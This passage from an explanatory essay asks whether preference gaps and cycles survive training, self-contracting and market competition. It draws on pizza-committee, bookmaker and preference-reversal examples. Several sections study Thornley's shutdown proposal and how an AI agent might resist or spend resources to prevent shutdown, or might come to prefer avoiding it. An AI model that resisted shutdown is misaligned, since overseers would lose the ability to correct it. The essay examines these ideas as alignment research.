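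*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that training could fill in an agent's missing preferences before any trading begins, as a designer might.

### Consistency that nobody rewarded

Agents can also learn consistent preferences that their training never tests. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some had one such goal and others had two in sequence. The researchers then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, with a hundred attempts at each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

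Nobody had traded with these agents or rewarded them for ranking objects consistently. The order seems to have come from how they generalised. For example, an agent trained to find a red cross tended to go for other crosses. If trained agents usually value objects by their features, cycles may be rare from the start, and money pumps would do little to explain why.

The experiment is less informative about gaps. In the experiment, an agent that goes to a cross 60% of the time and to a ring 40% of the time counts as ranking the cross higher, although it has no preference between them under the definition used here. Testing for a gap would require improving one of the objects and checking whether the agent still chose each some of the time. Brown and Young found that what an agent learned to value in its first stage of training often persisted through the second, even when the new goal was unrelated.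 A gap might persist in the same way if later training doesn't affect it.

Reinforcement learning can also produce intransitive choices when the learner has a short memory. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) proves this for a learner that chooses between two gambles at a time. If "preferring" a gamble means choosing it more often, the learner's preferences can violate transitivity in the long run. The model is mathematical and much simpler than a modern AI system.

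Training on one task can improve consistency elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues rewarded their models for accurate forecasts with honest probabilities, not for making related forecasts agree. In tests, the models' long-term forecasts still became much more consistent with one another. Forecasts that contradict each other cannot all be accurate, so rewarding accuracy somewhat discourages contradictions even when nobody bets against them.

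That pressure leaves many inconsistencies uncorrected. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models for the chances that a share price would move by various amounts. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a modest fall, 0.3833 to a modest rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. A trader who bought bets on both parts and sold a bet on the whole would profit whatever happened. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and it exploits inconsistent probabilities as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. The profit a trader could guarantee averaged about 0.002 per unit staked against the most consistent model and 0.2 against the least. The models' accuracy varied much less. These inconsistencies are in beliefs rather than preferences, but they fit the idea that training leaves flaws in place when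 they reduce the model's reward only slightly.

Developers may also train models for consistency directly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) lists several recent projects that train models to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Such training could close preference gaps as a side effect. A model that picks Leeds under one wording and Lisbon under another fails to meet this standard, even though it loses nothing by either answer.

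### Training with a trader in the loop

Training can also include the exploiter, as in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), which penalises a language model according to how much a trader could win from it by betting on logically related claims. Learning to predict text does not remove these opportunities, because the text contains disagreements. Suppose two groups of writers disagree about a claim and write in slightly different styles. A model that predicts their writing perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.6 when asked in one style and 0.4 in the other. A trader could buy a bet on the claim at 0.4, sell the same bet at 0.6, and keep the 0.2. More data would not help, because the model already predicts both groups correctly.

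In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training against the trader reduced the exploitable inconsistencies between claims and their negations about a hundredfold. But half of the runs produced a model that gave uninformative answers, which also leave a trader nothing to exploit. Adding a penalty for badly calibrated probabilities fixed this without reducing the model's accuracy at its task. In a larger model, near-perfect consistency came with near-total confidence on most questions, so some of that consistency reflected overconfidence rather than better judgement. The man faces the same problem when he stops losing money by never leaving teaching. His penalty falls to zero, but he has not learned the rule that would have let him keep both jobs open.

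Dragonevskiy also discusses a counterpart of the preference gap, in which a model gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose it would pay up to 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and would sell one for 60p or more. At 50p it neither buys nor sells, and the same is true at 49p or 51p. A result that goes back to the statistician Peter Walley shows that an agent with such ranges is safe from a guaranteed loss exactly when some consistent set of probabilities fits inside all of them. Here, a probability of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain fits, provided the model's range for no rain includes 0.5.

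Training against a trader who looks for guaranteed profit therefore puts no pressure on the model to narrow its ranges. But a model that would pay 60p for a ticket on rain and 60p for one on no rain loses 20p whatever the weather, and the training would correct that. This is the closest parallel in training to the claim that selection removes contradictions and leaves gaps. The parallel holds only if the trader is the sole source of pressure, and Dragonevskiy also wants to reward the model for precise forecasts, since otherwise it could answer every question with a range from 0 to 1. Dragonevskiy conjectures that the ranges would then settle at a width that matches the model's real uncertainty.

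### How much exploitability is worth removing

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected powerful AI systems to lose their exploitable habits because so much effort would go into making them competent. Critics agree that developers, commercial competition and AI systems that help train their successors will all tend to remove these habits, but they doubt that removing every one would be worth the effort.

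Few people are in a position to run a money pump. To exploit Mr. S., the department head has to know his preferences, want to take his money, and have three professorships to offer. Even if his preferences were consistent, someone could cheat him by lying about the jobs or by knowing more about the university's finances. Training that made him better at spotting lies might save him more money than training that removed his cycle. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation, because an agent with a detailed picture of the world has an enormous number of possible outcomes to compare.

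Exploitable habits may survive even strong competition. For example, a company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if every director has a consistent ranking. Boards still vote this way, presumably because rivals can rarely exploit the cycles or because voting has advantages that make up for them.

These doubts still allow the weaker prediction that training should bring agents closer to being unexploitable in the situations they are likely to meet, especially where someone stands to gain from their mistakes. The frequency of each kind of pump then matters as much as the loss it causes. If the man met his pump eleven times as often as Mr. S. met his, their average losses in the example would be about equal, and the total push on the man's choices would be about ten times as large.

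A further problem arises when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose Mr. S. could design an agent to negotiate for him and made it rank the jobs consistently by prestige. The agent would pay to exchange the assistant professorship for the full one, which Mr. S. likes less, so he has some reason to leave the cycle alone. The man choosing between the bakery and the school has less reason to object to a successor that always prefers teaching. It might give up £50 a year in salary to move from the bakery to the school, but he has no preference between the bakery and teaching for £50 less.

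## Whether agents with gaps have reason to close them

Training can close an agent's preference gaps, but an agent might also close them itself if it expected to do better without them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it would. Wentworth had previously defended the opposite view, that an agent can refuse to trade between two options in either direction without losing anything. The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise, and Thornley's shutdown proposal later gave Wentworth and Lorell a reason to write up the argument.

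### A contract between two pizza eaters

Wentworth and Lorell model an agent with gaps as a committee. Each member has complete preferences, and the committee swaps one option for another only if every member prefers the swap. The man who scores jobs for security and for adventure fits this model, with one member for each scale. In their example the members are Wentworth and Lorell themselves, who have to share a pizza:

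| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility for John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

David and John both put sausage first and cheese last, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which David ranks above pepperoni and mushroom and John ranks below both. The committee therefore has preference gaps between anchovy and mushroom and between anchovy and pepperoni.

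John and David receive three offers to swap whatever pizza they have for a randomly chosen one, and either of them can veto a swap. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet the two swaps together would turn mushroom into pepperoni, which both prefer. So before the offers begin, they sign a contract giving up these two vetoes. As a committee, they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, with no preference gaps left.

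This contract could still be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. Over 64 evenings, they would on average end up with these pizzas:

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | John gives his up, David does so two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
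| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both give up their vetoes, David gets anchovy less often. With the utilities above he still comes out slightly ahead, but he would be worse off if anchovy were worth 3.8 to him instead of 3. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by deciding at random, when the two sign the contract, whether each gives up his veto. Here John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability two thirds. Anchovy is then exactly as common as without a contract, and three mushroom pizzas in every 64 become pepperoni, so both gain however much either values anchovy.

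The same method is supposed to work for other numbers. John's concession makes anchovy more common and David's makes it less common, and both effects vary smoothly with the probability of the concession. If anchovy becomes too rare when both concessions are certain, as it does here, lowering the probability of David's concession far enough restores the original frequency. If anchovy becomes too common, lowering the probability of John's concession does the same.

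### Why only complete preferences would be stable

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, and so do the man's teaching job, the better-paid version of it, and the bakery. Strong incompleteness is therefore the same as having a preference gap.

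They claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain by signing a randomised contract with itself, which amounts to changing its own preferences or committing to act as if it had. They also claim that an agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete already has a utility function. Suppose it prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between pepperoni and olives. It must then have a preference between olives and mushroom, because otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It must prefer olives, because if it preferred mushroom to olives, it would also have to prefer pepperoni to olives. The toppings therefore fall into tiers, and numbering the tiers gives a utility function. Such an agent has no further contract to sign, so only complete preferences are stable.

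The step about olives works only if preferences are transitive, but the only stated assumption is that they contain no cycles. The diner who prefers onions to pineapple and pineapple to mushrooms, but wavers between onions and mushrooms, is not strongly incomplete and still has no utility function. The pizza committee is unaffected, because a committee that acts only when all its members agree has transitive preferences. But the argument gives no reason to expect every agent without a cycle to end up with a utility function.

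### What the contract takes for granted

To balance the two concessions, John and David have to know how often each offer will come. Suppose the only possible swaps are from mushroom to anchovy, which they expect to be offered once on average, and from anchovy to pepperoni, which they expect to be offered three times. If they balance the expected number of swaps, John always accepts the first swap and David accepts the second with a probability of one third. If they start an evening with mushroom and each offer comes once, in that order, the contract that was supposed to get them pepperoni leaves them with anchovy two times in three.

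Wentworth answers that the contract doesn't have to be the best one available. If some contract improves on having gaps, then an agent that does as well as it can has no gaps, whatever contract it ends up with. This is a fair reply if an improvement always exists, but in some situations there isn't one.

Suppose John and David have mushroom, the next offer is anchovy, and the chance of a later offer of pepperoni is only one in five. Without a contract, they never end up with anchovy. Any concession from John makes that outcome more frequent, and nothing David does can bring the frequency back to zero. If they accept anchovy and then take pepperoni when they can, David's average utility rises from 1 to 2.8, but John's falls from 2 to 1.4. John would gain only if the chance of pepperoni were above a half. Wentworth thinks cases like this arise because the examples are so small, and that an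 agent in a world full of possible trades would nearly always find something to exchange. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the argument about contracts does not establish.

John and David must also agree about the odds. If they expected different offers, they might find no pair of probabilities that suited both. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that they could bet with each other or buy insurance to make up the difference. Such disagreement is an obstacle for a company or a market. It matters less for a single AI system, which may have preference gaps but presumably has only one set of beliefs.

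### Thornley's dilemma

The veto rule is the most questionable premise. It is the same keep-what-you-have rule that makes the man with the job offers miss any gain he can reach only by first making a swap. John and David follow the rule without looking ahead, yet they sign a contract purely for the sake of later offers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and call it inconsistent myopia.

Thornley turned this inconsistency into a dilemma. If the agent is farsighted, John and David know that pepperoni will follow anchovy, so they can accept the anchovy and then take the pepperoni. Dynamic strong maximality allows this, and so does the Caprice Rule when applied to whole plans. John and David therefore don't need a contract and would not pay even a penny for one. If the agent is myopic, it keeps the mushroom and misses the pepperoni. But it never knew that pepperoni was coming, so the loss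 gives it no reason to change its preferences. According to Thornley, it has failed only in the way that someone fails by not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

The dilemma has a different result for Mr. S., whose preferences over professorships form a cycle. If he is myopic, he also has no reason to change his preferences, because every trade gives him a job he prefers to the one he had. But if he is farsighted and reasons by backward induction, he still pays the persistent department head $75. Foresight can therefore let an agent avoid the loss from a preference gap while keeping the gap, but an agent with cyclic preferences can foresee its loss, still incur it, and so have reason to change those preferences.

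Wentworth objects that an agent may plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be able to make. Thornley answers that it can treat each trade as a gamble. If the committee trades mushroom for anchovy and has a one in five chance of being able to trade for pepperoni next, it gets a gamble that David likes better than mushroom and John likes less. The committee has no preference between the gamble and mushroom, so neither accepting nor refusing is a mistake by its own standards. One could reply that accepting is better, because it never leaves the committee with a pizza it likes less than mushroom and sometimes leaves it with one it likes more. But an agent that always preferred options of that kind could end up with a preference cycle. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends Petersen's earlier result to cases where the agent is uncertain what will happen. Even then, an agent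 that combines dynamic strong maximality with backward induction never carries out a plan when it prefers another available one.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest removing the inconsistency by having each member value a pizza for what it might later be traded for. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, even someone who dislikes mushroom has reason to keep a mushroom pizza. That pizza is worth less when few offers remain, so these values change during the evening, and the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. But members who value pizzas this way are looking ahead, so Thornley's reply about farsighted agents applies to them.

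The dilemma leaves out agents that know they will be short-sighted. Someone who expects to be tired and hungry in the supermarket writes a shopping list at home. An AI system might know that it will have to make thousands of quick choices without time to plan each one. A complete ranking would suit such a system, since following one takes neither memory nor foresight. The system could instead keep its gaps and stick with what it has whenever it lacks a preference, but then it would miss gains that it could reach only by first making a swap. So an agent that is farsighted only some of the time can have a reason to close its gaps.

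### Losses that the agent never notices

*Why Not Subagents?* already contains another answer to the dilemma. The foresight could come from a designer, evolution, or gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network step by step to improve its score. The agent itself would not have to notice what it has missed.

Thornley accepts this but regards it as a different conclusion. According to the older coherence arguments, advanced agents would see the danger for themselves and become expected-utility maximisers whatever anyone wanted. If the pressure comes from a designer, the designer can choose to preserve the gaps. Cullen and colleagues did this with a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length. The agent gets the most reward by varying its choice at random, so training helps create the gap instead of closing it.

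Thornley also points out that even a farsighted designer may gain nothing by making the agent favour one option. Suppose a myopic man will face one of two equally likely situations, both of which start with a choice between a teaching job and a bakery job. In the first, taking the bakery job leads to a later offer of a better-paid teaching job, and in the second, taking the teaching job leads to a later offer of a better-paid bakery job. If he chooses teaching with probability p, the chance that he ends up with a job he could have had at better pay is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. If the first situation instead has a probability of 60%, the designer can reduce that chance to 40% by making him always choose the bakery job first, but reducing it further requires making him look ahead.

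The designer could still gain in another way. Suppose the man tosses a coin at both steps. He then has a three-in-eight chance of getting each job at ordinary pay and a one-in-eight chance of getting each at better pay. If the designer makes him always accept the better-paid job at the second step, each of the four outcomes has a one-in-four chance. For both jobs, some of the chance of ordinary pay has become a chance of better pay, which is an improvement however he compares teaching with baking. But he now always chooses better-paid teaching over ordinary baking and better-paid baking over ordinary teaching, while still tossing a coin between the ordinary versions. Unless he does this only at the second step, his gap has shrunk and may have become indifference. An outside process can therefore have reason to narrow a gap even when it has no reason to favour either side.

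An agent with a preference gap might do little to resist losing it. Someone who prefers teaching to the bakery has a reason not to come to prefer the bakery, because he would then make choices he now disprefers. Someone with a gap between the two seems to have no such reason. If he came to prefer the bakery, he would choose it every time, and he does not disprefer that choice now. Thornley has called this a serious limitation, because an agent that doesn't mind losing its gaps won't protect the ones that keep it shutdownable.

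An agent with preference gaps might object to closing them if it considered gambles. Thornley describes an ice cream shop that gives each customer a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. The server offers to bias the wheel towards any flavour for a dollar. A customer with no preference between the flavours will refuse, because the dollar would buy nothing she wants. If she later came to prefer mint, she might pay, and from her present point of view that dollar would be wasted. An agent that expects many chances to pay for better odds therefore has some reason to keep its gaps, provided it can foresee how a new preference would change its spending.

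### Trammelling

The Caprice Rule makes some of the man's later choices predictable. Trammelling is the worry that after enough choices he will behave just like an agent without gaps, even if his preferences never change. If so, rules that protect an agent from loss would also remove what made it different from an expected-utility maximiser.

Petersen counts an agent as trammelled only if its earlier choices reduce the options that it may choose. In a passage written with Eric Chen, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that this cannot happen to an agent that knows what choices lie ahead, or at least their odds. Such an agent picks a whole plan at the start and then carries it out. For example, a mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where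 it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. Petersen presents this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

The theorems cover agents that face choices they had never considered, in situations without chance events. If a surprise adds new routes to the same outcomes, the agent remains free to choose among all the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. If it adds new outcomes, some trammelling can occur, up to a limit. Petersen finds this limit by sorting the outcomes into classes, so that the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but cannot rank any two from different classes. The agent can always still choose the best outcome in each class, so it chooses freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

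Suppose the man has an unlimited gap between teaching and baking. His contracts then form two classes, and he ranks each class by pay. If he gives up teaching at full pay for the bakery, and the agency then unexpectedly offers him teaching at £50 less, he has to refuse. But if the agency offered him the best teaching contract and the best bakery contract together, he could still choose between them by tossing a coin.

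This result protects Thornley's agents better than it protects people. Suppose the man's gap closes once the teaching salary falls by more than £400. He can rank teaching at £450 less against both the bakery and teaching at full pay, but he can't rank those two against each other. His contracts therefore don't sort into separate classes, and the theorem doesn't apply. Thornley's proposed agent has unlimited gaps between futures of different lengths, so its futures do sort into separate classes. Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that anyone will offer the best contracts again. If every later teaching job pays less than the one he gave up, the man will stay at the bakery for good.

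### Whether planning only moves the problem to the start

Wentworth objected that Petersen's argument puts all the trammelling at the start, when the agent somehow picks a plan. From then on, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For the shutdown problem, Wentworth cares about what the agent does, not what it could have done. If an agent picks a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then works to keep it unpressed, it is no safer for the fact that it might have picked another plan.

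The pizza committee gives some support to this objection. Suppose John and David compare gambles by their average utilities and want a plan that no other plan beats for both of them. If they may also choose between plans at random, every such plan is the best one for some fixed weighting of their two utilities. The randomised contract, for example, is best for an agent that counts David's utility twice as much as John's. With those weights, anchovy and pepperoni are equally good, so leaving David's veto to chance makes the result no worse on average.

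Planning further ahead restricts them more. Suppose they start with cheese on two evenings, with three offers each time, and follow David's ranking on the first evening and John's on the second. Each ranking is the best possible for one of them, so neither evening's plan is a mistake on its own. The next table compares this with using the contract's ranking on both evenings:

| Plan for the two evenings | David's total | John's total |
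|---|---|---|
| David's ranking, then John's | 6.50 | 6.41 |
| The contract's ranking twice | 6.50 | 6.69 |

John loses 0.28 from taking turns and David gains nothing, so a committee that plans both evenings together will not do it. The longer the period it plans for, the more its choices have to fit a single weighting, although it can choose among many weightings at the start. This calculation assumes that the committee compares gambles by each member's average, which Thornley's neutral agent does not do.

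Petersen replied that the shutdown proposal needs the freedom at the start. An agent would mind which plan became more likely if it found only one acceptable, but not if it found several equally acceptable. Picking the bakery from a menu that also includes teaching and better-paid teaching does not show that an agent prefers the bakery, because it might pick better-paid teaching from the same menu next time. Petersen added that the freedom does not make an agent shutdownable on its own, and that Thornley's other conditions have to stop the agent from interfering with the button.

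By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had restated the issue in terms of behaviour. The agent should never spend resources to cause or prevent the button being pressed, but it should spend them to get better results whether or not the button is pressed. Wentworth said that if a capable agent in a rich environment could keep behaving this way, that would overcome the main obstacle to solving the shutdown problem. Petersen had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it followed both dynamic strong maximality and Thornley's conditions.

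Thornley has argued separately that trammelling would not make such an agent resist shutdown, at least when resisting requires the agent to give something up. Trammelling fills gaps with preferences but does not reverse existing preferences, and a neutral agent already prefers allowing shutdown to sacrificing something to resist it. That preference depends on a gap between early and late shutdown, so trammelling could undermine it by closing the gap. But to close the gap, the agent would first have to choose between a guaranteed early shutdown and a guaranteed late one. Thornley expects that a competent agent will never face that choice, because it will never treat shutdown at any particular time as impossible. If it did, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept ruinous bets against shutdown at that time.

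## What competition between traders and organisms removes

An agent with no reason to close its preference gaps may still lose out to agents without gaps. Economists have long studied this kind of pressure in betting and finance, where inconsistencies can cost money and other people make a living by finding them.

### One price or two

Suppose a bookmaker called Ann deals in tickets on a football match. Each ticket pays £1 if its result happens, and Ann will buy or sell any ticket at these prices: 50p for a home win, 30p for a draw and 30p for an away win. The prices add up to £1.10, but exactly one of the tickets will pay. A customer can sell her one of each for £1.10, pay out £1 after the match and keep 10p whatever the result. This is arbitrage, and the customer doesn't need to know anything about football to do it.

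*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) treats the absence of arbitrage opportunities as the basic principle of economic rationality. Nau and McCardle equate this principle with expected-utility maximisation where people can measure and exchange things in money. They also think individuals appear to optimise deliberately only because they have adapted to the market. On this view, Ann's prices would become consistent because customers kept collecting 10p from her.

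Beth, another bookmaker, has separate prices for buying and selling:

| Ticket | Beth buys at | Beth sells at |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 40p | 60p |
| Draw | 20p | 40p |
| Away win | 20p | 40p |

A customer who sells Beth all three tickets gets 80p and has to pay out £1. One who buys all three pays £1.40 and gets £1 back. No other combination guarantees a profit either, because the probabilities 50%, 25% and 25% fall within all her ranges, which meets Walley's condition, as restated by Dragonevskiy. If those were the true probabilities, no combination of trades with Beth would make the customer a profit on average, so at least one result must leave the customer with no profit.

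Beth has a preference gap between a home ticket and 50p. Bewley's explanation is that such traders take a range of probabilities seriously and keep what they have unless a trade looks better under all of them.

This caution can make Beth miss a sure gain. Suppose three customers come in one after another and offer her a home ticket for 45p, a draw ticket for 27p and an away ticket for 25p. She refuses each because it costs more than her buying price. Together the tickets would have cost 97p and were certain to pay £1, so she would have bought all three from a single customer. She loses the gain because she judges each offer alone, just as the man misses a better-paid teaching job because he would first have to move to the bakery.

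A bookmaker with consistent single prices of 50p, 25p and 25p would also turn down the draw ticket at 27p. But she would buy the home ticket at 45p, for an average gain of 5p by her own estimate. She prefers that to a certain 3p, so by her own standards she has missed nothing.

### A rival who bets

Missing a gain matters more if someone else collects it. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if it rains that day always costs 50p, and the true chance of rain is 55%. Beth would buy only at 40p or less and sell only at 60p or more, so she never trades. A rival who knows the true chance spends a tenth of his wealth on tickets each day, so his wealth grows by 10% when it rains and shrinks by 10% when it doesn't.

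The table gives the results after 1,000 days, 550 of them wet, for traders who each start with £1,000. Each trader who bets stakes the share of their wealth that would make it grow fastest if the probability they act on were correct.

| Trader | Wealth after 1,000 days |
|---|---|
| Acts on the true chance, 55% | About £150,000 |
| Has a range of 52% to 58% and acts on 52% | About £25,000 |
| Has a range of 40% to 60% and never bets (Beth) | £1,000 |
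| Loses 1% of his wealth to a money pump every day | About 4p |
| Is sure that the chance is 45% | Less than a tenth of a penny |

Beth has lost nothing, but she now holds less than 1% of the wealth that she and the best-informed trader have between them. Whether she survives depends on how selection works. If traders disappear only when they run out of money, she can survive indefinitely, but the victim of the pump cannot. If investors keep moving their money to whoever has grown fastest, they will soon leave Beth too.

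Economists use the term "market selection" for the movement of wealth towards traders who bet more successfully. In this example, it doesn't reward complete preferences as such. The trader who is sure of 45% has a single price for every ticket and does worse than anyone else. Someone who acts on one probability ends up richer than Beth only if that probability is between 50% and just under 60%. Beth would benefit from narrowing her range if she could learn more about the weather, but picking a number from it at random might ruin her.

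Economists call the trader with the narrower range ambiguity-averse. He judges each bet by the least favourable probability he takes seriously, so he stakes only 4% of his wealth a day. His wealth grows more slowly than the best-informed trader's, but much faster than that of someone who is confident and wrong. His preferences may be complete, because the rule can give every bet a definite value. A difference between someone's buying and selling prices therefore doesn't show that they have a preference gap.

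The pressure on Beth may also be temporary. Her rival profits only while somebody keeps selling tickets for 50p that are worth 55p. Those sellers lose on average, and as they run out of money the price should rise towards 55p. At that price, her rival earns nothing from knowing the true chance of rain, so Beth stops falling behind. New mistakes by other traders would start the process again.

### When exploiters compete for the same victim

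The victim of the pump in the table loses 1% a day because nobody offers him better terms. A second trader might offer the same swaps for half a per cent, and a third for less. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that this kind of competition can protect people with unusual preferences. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. The theorem allows consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but assumes their preferences are time-separable, meaning roughly that the value of what they consume on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on another.

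*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives an example of a consumer with supplies for three days. Each day she counts the later days half as much as the present one. On day 1 she therefore cares equally about days 2 and 3, and she wrongly expects to do so on day 2 as well. If the supplies are loaves of bread, she might start with 3 for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3.

A trader with no competitors offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 loaves instead. She accepts because an even split between the later days makes up for the smaller total. On day 2 she now cares more about that day than the next, so the trader offers her 1.84 loaves now and 0.92 tomorrow for her 1.46 and 1.46. She accepts again. She ends up with less bread on every day than she had originally, and the trader has gained about a third of a loaf.

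If several traders compete, they have to offer her one loaf for one loaf. She then moves half a loaf from day 2 to day 3, changes her mind the next morning and moves it back:

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Her preferences are as inconsistent as before, but they now cost her nothing. They change over time rather than forming a cycle like Mr. S.'s, but competition could work similarly for him. If several department heads wanted to sell him the same swaps, the fee should fall from $25 towards the cost of the paperwork. He would keep changing jobs but lose little money, so selection would have little to act on.

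Paperwork costs can still add up. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) consider markets with trading costs, where a loss-making series of trades is plausible only if the consumer mispredicts her own behaviour. The woman with the loaves does mispredict hers, but Mr. S. can foresee everything he will do and still pay the persistent department head.

Competition also doesn't ensure that people make good use of what they keep. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 loaves for three days, trades freely at fair prices and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. She still has six loaves and no trader has made a profit, but on each day she would rather have had the original arrangement. A process that rewarded her for the number of loaves she owned would not penalize these trades, but one that rewarded her satisfaction would.

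When sellers can hide part of the price, competition may not prevent exploitation. Suppose it costs a bank $100 a year to run an account. Half the customers overlook $90 in extra fees, and the others avoid the fees with effort that they value at $10. Banks compete by lowering the price of opening an account until they break even, at $55. Careless customers then pay $145 in total, while careful ones bear a cost of $65, including their effort. A new bank with no hidden fees would have to charge everyone $100. It could tell careless customers how much they were losing, but they would then do better to stay with their current bank and avoid the fees.

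No bank makes money by correcting its customers' mistakes, so customers may stay exploitable even when many banks compete. Laibson calls this the curse of education. Competition removes banks that lose money, and the survivors depend on careless customers. Those customers still have a reason to learn, but they have to notice the loss themselves.

### People who were pumped until they stopped

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people learn from such losses. Most of the experiments concern preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) gives a pair of bets that several experiments used. The safer bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The riskier bet has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. On average they pay almost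 the same, $3.86 and $3.85.

When offered two bets, many people choose the safer one but ask for more money to part with the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this in 32.1% of cases in a 1971 experiment with real payoffs. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, occurred in only 4.8%, so carelessness can't easily explain the pattern. They later found the same pattern among gamblers using their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

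Suppose a woman values the riskier of two bets at $5 and the safer one at $3, but chooses the safer one when offered both. A trader can exploit this by selling her the riskier bet for $4.99, letting her exchange it for the safer one, and buying that back for $3.01. She then has no bet and is $1.98 poorer.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through losses of this kind. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) explain in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that participants whose choices and prices disagreed had to carry out the cycle of trades that their answers implied. They lost money each time and quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also applied what they had learned to new pairs of bets.

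In later experiments, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren asked people who had been through a money pump about hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Reversals became less common there too, although no trader could profit from those answers. People mainly changed their answers by putting lower prices on the riskier bets. Cherry and Shogren then found similar effects when they explained money pumps with examples instead of taking anyone's money.

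These people seem to have changed their valuations rather than keeping them and adopting a rule for refusing bad trades. That supports the claim that exploitation removes inconsistent preferences themselves. But Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn the same lesson in ordinary markets. People in the laboratory lose money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss. They rarely meet such transparent exploitation elsewhere except in confidence tricks, which they probably avoid with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers.

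It is also uncertain how often preference reversal involves a real preference cycle. If the woman's prices express the same preferences as her choices, her answers form a cycle: she prefers the riskier bet to $4, $4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. But asking for a price may draw her attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a choice may not. Her preferences would then depend on the question.

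To rule this out, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had earlier run experiments in which people only made choices, between a safer bet and a riskier one and between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Braga reports that 13.9% of 1,856 sets of three choices formed the cycle matching the usual reversal, and 2.9% formed the opposite cycle. Cycles became less common when the researchers displayed the two bets separately, which made it harder to compare what each would pay if the same number came up. So some reversals probably reflect preference cycles, and others come from the way people set prices.

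### Markets where nobody runs a pump

Loomes and colleagues studied what happens when people trade repeatedly but nobody makes them pay for contradicting themselves. They tested preference reversal and another well-known pattern, in which people ask much more to give up an item than they would pay to get it. Like Beth's two prices, this leaves a range of prices at which someone will neither buy nor sell, so some economists read it as a sign of incomplete preferences.

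Suppose a man values a bet at £3 but bids £5 for it in an auction. If the price is £4, he overpays and has a reason to bid less next time, but if it is £2, the same bid costs him nothing. Under what Loomes and colleagues call the market discipline hypothesis, people correct only the mistakes that cost them money. Inconsistencies should then fade from market prices, though some people whose bids don't affect the price may remain inconsistent.

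The 175 participants, all students, traded in groups of five or seven. One bet gave them a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. Each group held auctions for buying and for selling each bet, and repeated every auction six times. The price was always the group's median valuation. At the end, each participant chose between the two bets.

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank. In the first round, the median trader's selling price was significantly higher than the median trader's buying price for both bets. By the sixth round, this difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, though a smaller one remained when the researchers compared each individual's own prices. Preference reversals lasted much better:

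| Participants, out of 175 | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reversal, by selling price | 49 | 42 |
| Opposite reversal, by selling price | 10 | 19 |
| Usual reversal, by buying price | 39 | 41 |
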